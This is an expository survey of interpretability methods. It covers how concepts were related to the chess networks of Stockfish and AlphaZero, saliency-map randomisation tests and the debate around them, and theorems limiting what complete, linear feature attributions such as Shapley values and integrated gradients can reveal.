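Chess teachers use concepts such as "passed pawn" and "exposed king", which a list of piece values doesn't include. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used Shapley values to relate Stockfish's network to concepts like these. They used Stockfish 14.1, which still had the hand-written evaluation with its thirteen named terms. For 100,000 randomly chosen positions, they recorded the value of each term, the hand-written score and the network's score. Then they fitted a weighted sum of the thirteen terms to the network's scores, to see how much of the network's behaviour these terms could reproduce.

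Unlike Spinnato, they divided up R², the share of the variation in the scores that the fitted sum accounts for. Each concept's credit is the rise in R² when it is added to the sum, averaged over the orders in which the concepts could be added. This analysis is global, so it can't show why one particular position scored +154 centipawns.

| Concept | Network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
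| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Seven others | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win, and "imbalance" rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. The right-hand column adds up to 1 because the hand-written score is the sum of these terms.

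Shares of R² should add up to R², so the left-hand total implies that the concepts account for about 75% of the variation in the network's scores. That conflicts with the text of the paper, which gives less than 50%, and with Pálsson's later figure of approximately 50%. Either way, any weighted sum of the thirteen terms leaves at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

In the table, king safety's share is less than a quarter as large for the network as for the hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson argue that the network evaluates king safety differently and better, so the small share doesn't mean that king safety matters little to it. They picked out positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-written evaluation often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network was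 more realistic. The network also recognised forks and promoting pawns without any search. They inspected these positions by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the table, but it fits the network's much greater playing strength.

The 0.019 therefore measures how useful Stockfish's old king safety formula is for predicting the network's score. The formula is easy to confuse with a chess player's idea of king safety because they share a name.

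### How AlphaZero's value estimate changed during training

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked a similar question about a network that had never seen a human game. AlphaZero's network returns both a policy and a value v, its estimate of the outcome, between −1 and 1. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network over a million steps of training. For each copy they fitted a formula that predicts v from concept values c₁, c₂ and so on:

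predicted v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function maps the sum to the range from −1 to 1, as the last step of AlphaZero's own value calculation does. The weights w show how strongly each concept is associated with the value at that stage of training. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and tested the formula on 30,000 others.

The researchers first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 steps, the weights had settled near the values in chess books, which nobody had given to AlphaZero. They then used six terms from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, scaled so that their weights could be compared. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Space, which measures control of territory, began to matter later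 and kept a low weight. Imbalance contributed almost nothing.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, provided a partly independent check. Before he had seen their other results, McGrath and colleagues gave him random samples of 100 games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had a crude sense of material and the one from 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw improvement mainly in king safety. His account roughly matches the order in which the weights grew, so the timeline is less likely to be an accident of the fitting, although one expert's impressions can't confirm the exact steps.

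### What the names assume

An explanation that uses named concepts can cover many positions, while piece values apply to only one. For example, "king safety comes after material" is a claim about how AlphaZero learns, and a chess player can understand and dispute it.

But someone has to choose the concepts in advance and write a program for each one. McGrath and colleagues admit that their choice of Stockfish 8 was arbitrary and that another engine or version of Stockfish would have defined the concepts differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies how the layers of a chess network select moves, still takes its concepts from Stockfish 8.

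The fitted weights also show only correlation. The weight for king safety would rise even if the network instead used something that usually accompanies king safety, such as the number of pieces near the king. The normal remedy is to change one concept and hold the others fixed. This is harder than removing one piece at a time, because chess concepts are connected. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from check. Moving the queen out of reach of capture puts the king in check, so two concepts change.

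Some researchers look for concepts inside the network with probes, small models that predict a concept from the activity of one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the score may not depend on it. Pálsson tested this by training versions of Stockfish's network on data that left out positions showing a given concept, then measuring how much playing strength they lost. The correlation between a probe's accuracy and this loss was only about 0.7, and it came from a handful of concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that probes of a chess network reached up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but did worse in the deeper ones. Accuracy also dropped in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, making memorised openings useless.

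Lists of single concepts, like single removals, can also miss what matters only in combination. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) examined short programs, written by language models, that try to identify which side has the advantage. In the two most successful runs, 76% of the programs used at least two chess concepts, compared with 32% in the two least successful. These percentages are rough, because there were only 88 programs and another language model did the labelling. Even so, a weighted sum like the ones fitted to Stockfish and AlphaZero gives each concept a fixed weight, regardless of the others. It can't represent that an exposed king matters much more when the opponent still has a queen, unless someone adds that combination to the list.

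## Image classifiers: gradient heat maps and the randomisation tests

Researchers who study image classifiers usually attribute the score to pixels, so they don't have to define concepts such as king safety. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one number for each class it can recognise. Its score for a single class, such as "junco" (a small bird), is therefore a function from a picture to a number, just as an evaluation function takes a position and returns a number. Any heat-map method that explains the junco score could also explain a value network's score.

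Pixels suit gradients better than chess pieces do, and there are far more of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000, so blanking them one at a time would take about 50,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation works backwards from the output and calculates the gradient for every pixel in a single pass.

### Six kinds of map

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give formulas for the most common maps. Let S(x) be the class score for a picture x, and xᵢ one of its pixel values. The plain gradient map gives each pixel its slope:

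gradientᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A second map, gradient times input, multiplies that slope by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In Shannon's chess function, the gradient for mobility is always its weight, 0.1. Gradient times input gives mobility's contribution to a particular score, such as +0.6 when White has six more moves than Black.

Gradient maps of large networks tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to N copies of the picture and averaging their maps:

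SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) · sum over n of [ gradientᵢ at x + gₙ ]

Each gₙ is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that the analyst chooses.

Integrated gradients need a baseline x̄, often a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies it by how far that pixel has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂S/∂xᵢ at x̄ + α(x − x̄) ] dα

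Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called completeness that Shapley values also have. For the product x₁ · x₂, on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope with respect to x₁ equals α, which averages 1/2. Each input therefore gets 1/2, the same as its Shapley value.

For a linear function and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients reduce to gradient times input. (Adebayo and colleagues print half that amount, apparently by a slip, since the average of a constant slope is the slope itself.)

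Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any ReLU that output 0. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it at any ReLU where the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative. Its maps look crisp, but their values are no longer slopes of the score.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter k produces a grid Aᵏ that records how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last such layer, weights each one by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

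wₖ = (1/Z) · sum over i and j of ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM = max(0, sum over k of wₖ · Aᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in a grid. The result is a blurred patch over the region that raised the score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this patch by the Guided Backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

### A score that has stopped rising

These maps can disagree completely even for a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

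The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, which is called saturation, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. The method therefore attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 average the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 1/2:

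IG = (2 − 0) · 1/2 = 1

The attribution equals the whole rise in the output. SmoothGrad detects the slope only when the noise moves a copy of the input below x = 1. With σ = 0.5, this happens to about 2% of the copies, so SmoothGrad's attribution is about 0.02. With σ = 1, it is about 0.16.

Guided Backpropagation also gives 0 at x = 2, and it still gives 0 at x = 0.5, where the true slope is 1. Increasing x there raises the output by shrinking max(0, 1 − x), a term that lowers the output. The method gives 0 because it discards the negative gradient through that term.

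The gradient of 0 is correct for small changes, since making x slightly larger or smaller than 2 doesn't change the output. The 1 from integrated gradients is correct for the rise from the baseline, but a reader can't tell from it that x = 1 would have been enough to produce the same output. It also depends on where the path starts. From a baseline of 1, the output never changes, so integrated gradients also give 0.

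The winning chances that Spinnato used saturate too, so a gradient taken in a won position makes everything look unimportant, including whatever won it.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Researchers had many maps to choose from and no true importances to check them against, so they often judged the maps by how convincing they looked. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps met a minimum requirement, which is that the map for a trained network should differ from the map for a network that has learned nothing.

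The model-randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again for the same picture. It does this for whole networks, for one layer at a time, and in a cascade from the output layer down towards the pixels. The label-randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after training on random diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

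The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and randomised in 17 steps. The experiments also used two smaller types of network, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The label test used only these smaller networks.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which check whether the maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, once with the signs of the attributions and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a baseline for no similarity, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

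The plain gradient passed both tests, and the paper reports that Grad-CAM did too. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. In one example, a version of Inception was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the one with random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

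After several steps of randomisation, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed a recognisable junco, and their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When the correlation included the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the summary suggests, because on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's blurred patches may score high because SSIM compares local structure, but the result already showed that the choice of measure could decide which methods pass.

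### Why an untrained network gives a plausible map

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training, yet its output looked strikingly like several of the maps. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had failed the randomisation tests.

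Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance with a very small network. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at each place and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds into nine ReLUs, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the ones that are on. In an even patch of sky, the nine ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map, even if the filter weights are random. They suggest, more tentatively, that something similar happens in deep networks.

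The bird remained visible under integrated gradients for a simpler reason. Gradient times input multiplies by the picture, and integrated gradients multiply by the picture minus the baseline. Most of an MNIST image, for example, is black, and against a black baseline each black pixel gets exactly 0 whatever the network's weights are, so the outline of the digit stays in the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues confirmed that this multiplication carries the picture's structure into the map in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). They also found that conclusions from images did not transfer directly to text.

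### The reply: did the tasks decide the outcome?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted that a useful map must depend on the network but objected to testing this on MNIST and ImageNet. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond most strongly to the digit, so the two maps could match even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the weights. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

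In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns and also which pictures the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to average the effect over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = sum over t of [ map(x; Mₜ) − map(x; M′) ] · P(t | x)

Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given picture x. The original test is the special case that includes only natural tasks.

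They then built tasks for which a trained network has to look somewhere unusual:

- They deleted half of the digit from some MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network, although these were the same kind of images as in the original test.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. For the same image, each network's map highlighted the object it needed.
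- They joined two small ImageNet pictures, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while a random network's maps marked both.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did equally well on the mixed images. This is good evidence against the strongest conclusion from 2018, that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. But the evidence is limited because Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps without similarity scores, covered only these two methods, and did not repeat the label test.

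Yona and Greenfeld's results don't make the method safe on ordinary photographs. For a picture of one bird in the middle of the frame, a trained network and a randomised one will still produce much the same map, even if their maps would differ on mixed images. The revised criterion is also lenient, because a difference on one task can be enough to pass. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that it may be too weak to tell the existing methods apart. This kind of confounding is probably less of a concern in chess, because a position with many pieces that could each matter is more like their mixed images than like a single digit.

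### Noise scores well, and randomising the top leaves the bottom

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the randomisation tests and a test that covers parts of the picture. They ranked the regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by each method's map, covered the top 30 with blurred patches, and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though it does worst when the weights are random. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it up at each layer, also beat those three methods.

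Part of their explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM includes this factor for two maps A and B:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the plain gradient gets some of its good score for being noisy.

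The other part concerns the cascade, which randomises layers starting from the output. While the lower layers are still intact, they determine which regions of the picture produce strong responses, and random layers on top mostly preserve that pattern. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how often random weights would break it. If one group of responses is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group makes the larger contribution at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single late layer barely changed many of the 1,000 class scores, so an accurate map should hardly change either.

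Binder and several co-authors helped invent LRP, which does badly on the randomisation test, so they had a stake in the outcome. But their argument about noise is mathematical, and anyone can check it. They still accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights affect the map at all, and reject it only as a way to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing the maps. This made the gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict, but the gap between the best and worst methods on one network shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34. So noise seems to account for a fairly small part of the differences between methods.

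The other version doesn't compare maps with each other. It measures how disordered a map is, using the entropy ξ of its attribution values, and calculates the relative increase once all the weights are random:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the order from 2018. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes-or-no check. The ranking is not very reliable, because a map of random numbers sometimes ranked above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP, though only by small margins.

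### What a pass is worth

Passing the model test shows that the network's weights affect the map, and passing the label test shows that the training labels affect it. Neither result shows that the map highlights the right pixels. For example, a program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and printed the resulting noise would pass the model test almost perfectly.

Stockfish's old board of piece values is a less artificial example. Each value was a difference between two outputs of the network, so random weights would have produced quite different values. The board would almost certainly have passed the randomisation tests, even though its values added up to +16.2 for a position that scored +1.54.

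Researchers can also adjust a method until it passes the randomisation tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) took gradient times input, compared the maps for all the classes instead of using only the chosen one, and set some pixels to zero based on the comparison. The adjusted maps passed, and the paper suggests that the change may also remove irrelevant pixels.

Failing a randomisation test is more informative than passing one. If a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map can't be used to find mistakes in what the network learned. But this result applies only to the networks and pictures tested, and Yona and Greenfeld showed that a different task can change it.

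### Work since 2025

Researchers still run the test routinely, mostly as the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommended. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to a new kind of mask, which needed checking because it looks like an edge detector's output. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the masks from trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.278 and selected almost entirely different regions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections to the test but still uses it as one of several diagnostics.

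Other recent results show that the outcome of a randomisation test can depend on which layers are randomised and how the maps are compared. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising only one particular layer left a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original map, which looks like a clear failure, but randomising the layers in sequence, from either end, gave correlations between −0.24 and 0.30. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from before and after randomisation with several measures, two of which gave conflicting results for the same kind of map. Cosine similarity was 0.963, close to its maximum of 1, but the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values get a high cosine similarity almost automatically.

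A similarity score is easier to interpret alongside a baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting network and to five randomised copies of it. The trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled each other. The study also compared the maps with the input, which would reveal the kind of leakage that kept the junco visible. It found almost no similarity to the input in where the attributions fell, but some in their size for each weather variable.

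*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the cascade on three image networks, including a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches. Some maps again kept part of their structure with every weight random. For one version of LRP on the transformer, the rank correlation was still 0.454. The paper also measured the routes by which credit travels back from the score to the pixels, and these changed drastically as soon as randomisation began, even where the maps still looked alike. So the method does depend on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when it adds up the routes into one number per pixel. This doesn't help someone who sees only the heat map, and the paper accepts that the maps themselves still fail the test.

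All sides now accept that a map should depend on the network, but Guided Backpropagation's reputation is still unsettled because its rank depends on the task, the similarity measure and the order of randomisation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument beyond heat maps. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports that probes and several other interpretation methods also produce plausible findings in random networks, and it recommends a randomised network as a routine control. It calls this "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network can all pass.

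## A proof that some attributions cannot answer "what if" questions

A randomisation test can show that a heat map depends on what the network learned, but not whether the map can be used to predict how the score would change if one feature were slightly larger. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that any complete and linear attribution method, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at such questions. The result holds when the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, such as neural networks.

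### Three functions of one input

The problem already appears with a single input. Take a baseline of 0 and explain these two functions at x = 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1. With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the whole difference, which is 1 for both functions. Integrated gradients give the same result by averaging the slope between 0 and 1. The slope of f is always 1, and the slope of g falls steadily from 3 to −1, so both slopes average 1.

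At x = 1, however, f is rising, while g is falling because it peaked at x = 0.75. A third function, h(x) = x² − x, is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its attribution is 0, even though it has the same slope as f at x = 1.

| Function | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
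| h(x) = x² − x | 0 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

Suppose g is a lender's score and x measures how much credit an applicant already has. Some credit shows experience with repayments, but too much suggests trouble. The attribution of 1 is correct in that the applicant scores better than somebody with no credit. But an applicant who took it as a reason to borrow more would get a lower score.

The attribution compares x with the baseline, but the applicant is asking how the function behaves near x. A better calculation can't help, because any complete method must give 1 for both f and g.

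### Completeness, linearity and two assumptions

Let φⱼ(f, x) be the attribution that a method gives feature j when it explains function f at input x. The baseline can be a random input B instead of a single point, as when SHAP replaces missing features with values from the data. A method is complete if, for every function and input,

φ₁(f, x) + φ₂(f, x) + … + φ_d(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(B)]

Here d is the number of features and E[f(B)] is the average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, for any functions f and g and any number c,

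φⱼ(f + c·g, x) = φⱼ(f, x) + c·φⱼ(g, x)

If an engine added the scores of two networks, for example, a linear method would give each piece the sum of its two attributions.

The proof uses functions that are sums of one-input terms, F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). For these, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree, because both give each feature the difference in its own term:

φⱼ(F, x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Bⱼ)]

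The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The same is true of Stockfish's old piece values, which didn't add up to the score.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must sometimes give the feature a value outside the range that the question is about. If the question is about small changes to an applicant's income, for example, the baseline has to include people with quite different incomes. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a function's behaviour inside that range doesn't determine its behaviour outside it.

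### What counts as guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in feature j would raise or lower a model's output. The user knows the class of models it comes from, sees its attributions, and answers "raises" or "lowers" by some rule, which may involve chance.

The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering "raises" when that is correct, for the model on which it does worst. Its specificity is the corresponding worst-case probability of correctly answering "lowers". A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can beat this kind of guessing:

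sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Any rule receives the same attribution, 1, for both f and g, so it outputs "raises" with the same probability p for both. It is correct for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum can't exceed 1.

### The general proof

With many features and an arbitrary baseline, the argument needs a similar pair of models, with opposite answers to the question and identical attributions. This is how to build one:

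1. Choose two functions of feature j that have the same value at xⱼ but behave differently within the range the question is about. One might rise there while the other falls.
2. Extend both functions beyond that range. The baseline has some weight there, so raising or lowering a function there changes its average over the baseline. Adjust one of them until the two averages are equal. The assumption of a rich class ensures that both results are possible models.
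3. Add the same terms for all the other features to both functions.

Feature j now has the same attribution in both models, because its two terms have the same value at xⱼ and the same baseline average. The other features have identical terms, so their attributions match too. The rule must therefore treat the models alike, and the argument about p applies again.

Comparing Shapley values with integrated gradients wouldn't help either. The two methods give the same attributions for these models, so a user would find perfect agreement and still have to guess the answer to a "what if" question.

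### How much a worst case matters

The theorem guarantees that any rule will fail on some pair of models. Its most important limit is that it doesn't establish how often trained models resemble such a pair. A rule might be right about nearly every network that people train and still do no better than guessing in the worst case.

For some simple functions, wrong answers are common. With a baseline of 0, the attribution of h at any x between 0 and 1 is x² − x, which is negative, but the slope of h is positive whenever x is above 0.5. If every x in that range is equally likely, the attribution gives the wrong sign for the slope half the time. But h is hand-picked, and a trained network may behave quite differently.

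Bilodeau and colleagues also report that, once the task is defined exactly, simply evaluating the model many times can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. This practical result makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity, although it doesn't mean that attributions are always as bad as guessing.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate parts. It compared the attributions with the effects of changing those features directly. Most of the apparent links between the two disappeared after statistical correction, and agreement among attribution methods did not predict their agreement with the real effects. But attributions for individual inputs did carry some information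 about the direction of an effect, and they detected inserted sentiment well above chance, though they failed to locate deletions.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models such as Shannon's chess function, because their slope is the same everywhere. If f(x) = w·x + b, the attribution is w times x minus the baseline average, or w·(x − average). Dividing by (x − average) gives w, from which a user can calculate the effect of any change in x. This fails only when x equals the baseline average, where the attribution is 0 whatever w is. Dividing g's attribution in the same way gives 1, but g's slope at x = 1 is −1.

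### When a zero means that a feature is unused

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to two practical tasks. One is algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change an unfavourable decision, as in the lender example. The other is finding spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in training but don't cause it. An X-ray classifier might rely on a mark that one hospital prints on its images. If the classifier responded to that mark as h responds to x, the mark could get an attribution of 0 and go undetected.

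The attribution of h is 0 at x = 1 but −0.25 at x = 0.5, so looking at many inputs may help. Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this method can discard a feature that affects the output. Its example is a function of two features on data points that form a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of exactly 0 at every point on the ring, yet the output clearly varies with it.

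The example works because SHAP mixes feature values from different data points, which produces inputs off the ring. The function's outputs at those inputs are chosen to cancel the first feature's effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that the average includes the mixed inputs. They proved that a small average then justifies discarding the feature. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values, even when its estimates are inaccurate.

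So if the user checks them over a wide enough set of inputs, complete and linear attributions can show whether a feature matters, but not whether increasing it at a particular input would raise the output. The method would also be awkward in chess, where shuffling could put two pieces on the same square.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether raising x from 1 to any value up to 1.1 would lower the output. The user can run the model on a few counterfactual inputs, which are inputs built to test what the model would output if something were different. Two queries, at x = 1.05 and x = 1.1, are enough to tell f and g apart. The output of g falls from 1 to 0.945 and then 0.88, while f outputs 1.05 and 1.1.

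If the function could be anything, its output could still change unexpectedly between queries. A limit on the slope bounds that change. For example, if the slope always stays between -2 and 2, queries spaced 0.01 apart determine every output between them to within 0.01.

The computation required depends on how many features may change together, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with that number. Even with two possible values per feature, ten features have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. On the largest machines, Stockfish could score a million positions in well under a second, but no computer could cover all the combinations of pixels in a photograph.

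Many practical questions are much narrower. A player who wants to know how the score would change if the knight on f5 stood on d4 needs only one extra evaluation. But the answer doesn't carry over to other questions, whereas a heat map appears to cover every feature at once.

Stating the question also makes an attribution easier to interpret. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to assumptions such as the reference input, the path from that input and the way the method perturbs features. A reader who knows the reference input can at least see that the attribution of 1 for g comes from a comparison with x = 0.

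### How far a gradient can be trusted

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for questions about very small changes, the plain gradient succeeds where Shapley values and integrated gradients fail. At x = 1, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which is what the applicant needed to know.

A user can't tell from the gradient alone how small a change must be for the gradient to predict correctly whether the output rises or falls. At x = 0.7, the slope of g is 0.2, so a tiny increase in x raises the output. But an increase of 0.2 takes x past the peak and lowers the output from 1.12 to 1.08. A user who also knew that the slope of g changes by 4 for each unit of x could work out that the output is certain to rise only for increases smaller than 0.1.

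Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this difficulty into a broader negative result. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given its class and its output at x. They call an explanation informative only if it rules out enough of these functions to leave a less complex set, meaning one whose functions are less able to fit random labels of +1 and −1. (*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper with a similar title to Bilodeau and colleagues', is about ranking correlated features.)

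For linear functions, the gradient is informative because the output and slope at one point determine the whole function. For the class of all differentiable functions, it isn't. It isn't even informative for functions that must stay very close to a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles. For example, take

k(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

This function stays within 0.01 of the line, so increasing x by 0.1 always raises the output by between 0.08 and 0.12. But its slope varies between −9 and 11. At many points the gradient is steeply negative, which correctly predicts the effect of increasing x only for extremely small steps.

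Günther and colleagues reach similar conclusions about other methods. They find that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, unless the trees are shallow. They also conjecture that a function with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple.

Their standard is demanding because an explanation meets it only by narrowing down the function as a whole. A user who cares only about tiny changes at one input can still rely on the gradient. Their results also leave room for better explanations. The gradient becomes informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are low, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of x. Such guarantees would also make the repeated queries conclusive, because they limit how the model can behave between queries.

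### Giving up completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond to the theorem by questioning the properties that researchers require of attributions. They read it as showing that, under very general assumptions, a large positive attribution doesn't prove that a feature is important. They object in particular to combining completeness with the rule that a feature with no effect on the output must get 0. If a function depends on only one feature, these two requirements force that feature's attribution to equal the output minus the baseline output, which is why f and g got the same attribution.

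They also show that adding linearity makes the attributions of a smooth function resemble gradient times input:

attribution = gradient · (x − baseline) + remainder

The size of the remainder depends on how much the function curves, and it is 0 for a linear function. For g at x = 1, the first part is −1 and the remainder is +2, so the total is 1. The remainder reverses the sign here, so the resemblance is a poor guide for functions that curve strongly.

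Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They begin with very simple functions that equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it, and choose attributions for those. Any continuous function is approximately a weighted sum of many small boxes, so linearity then determines its attributions as well. In their introductory example, with two features between 0 and 1, the first feature gets the average output over all values of the second:

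φ₁(f, x) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

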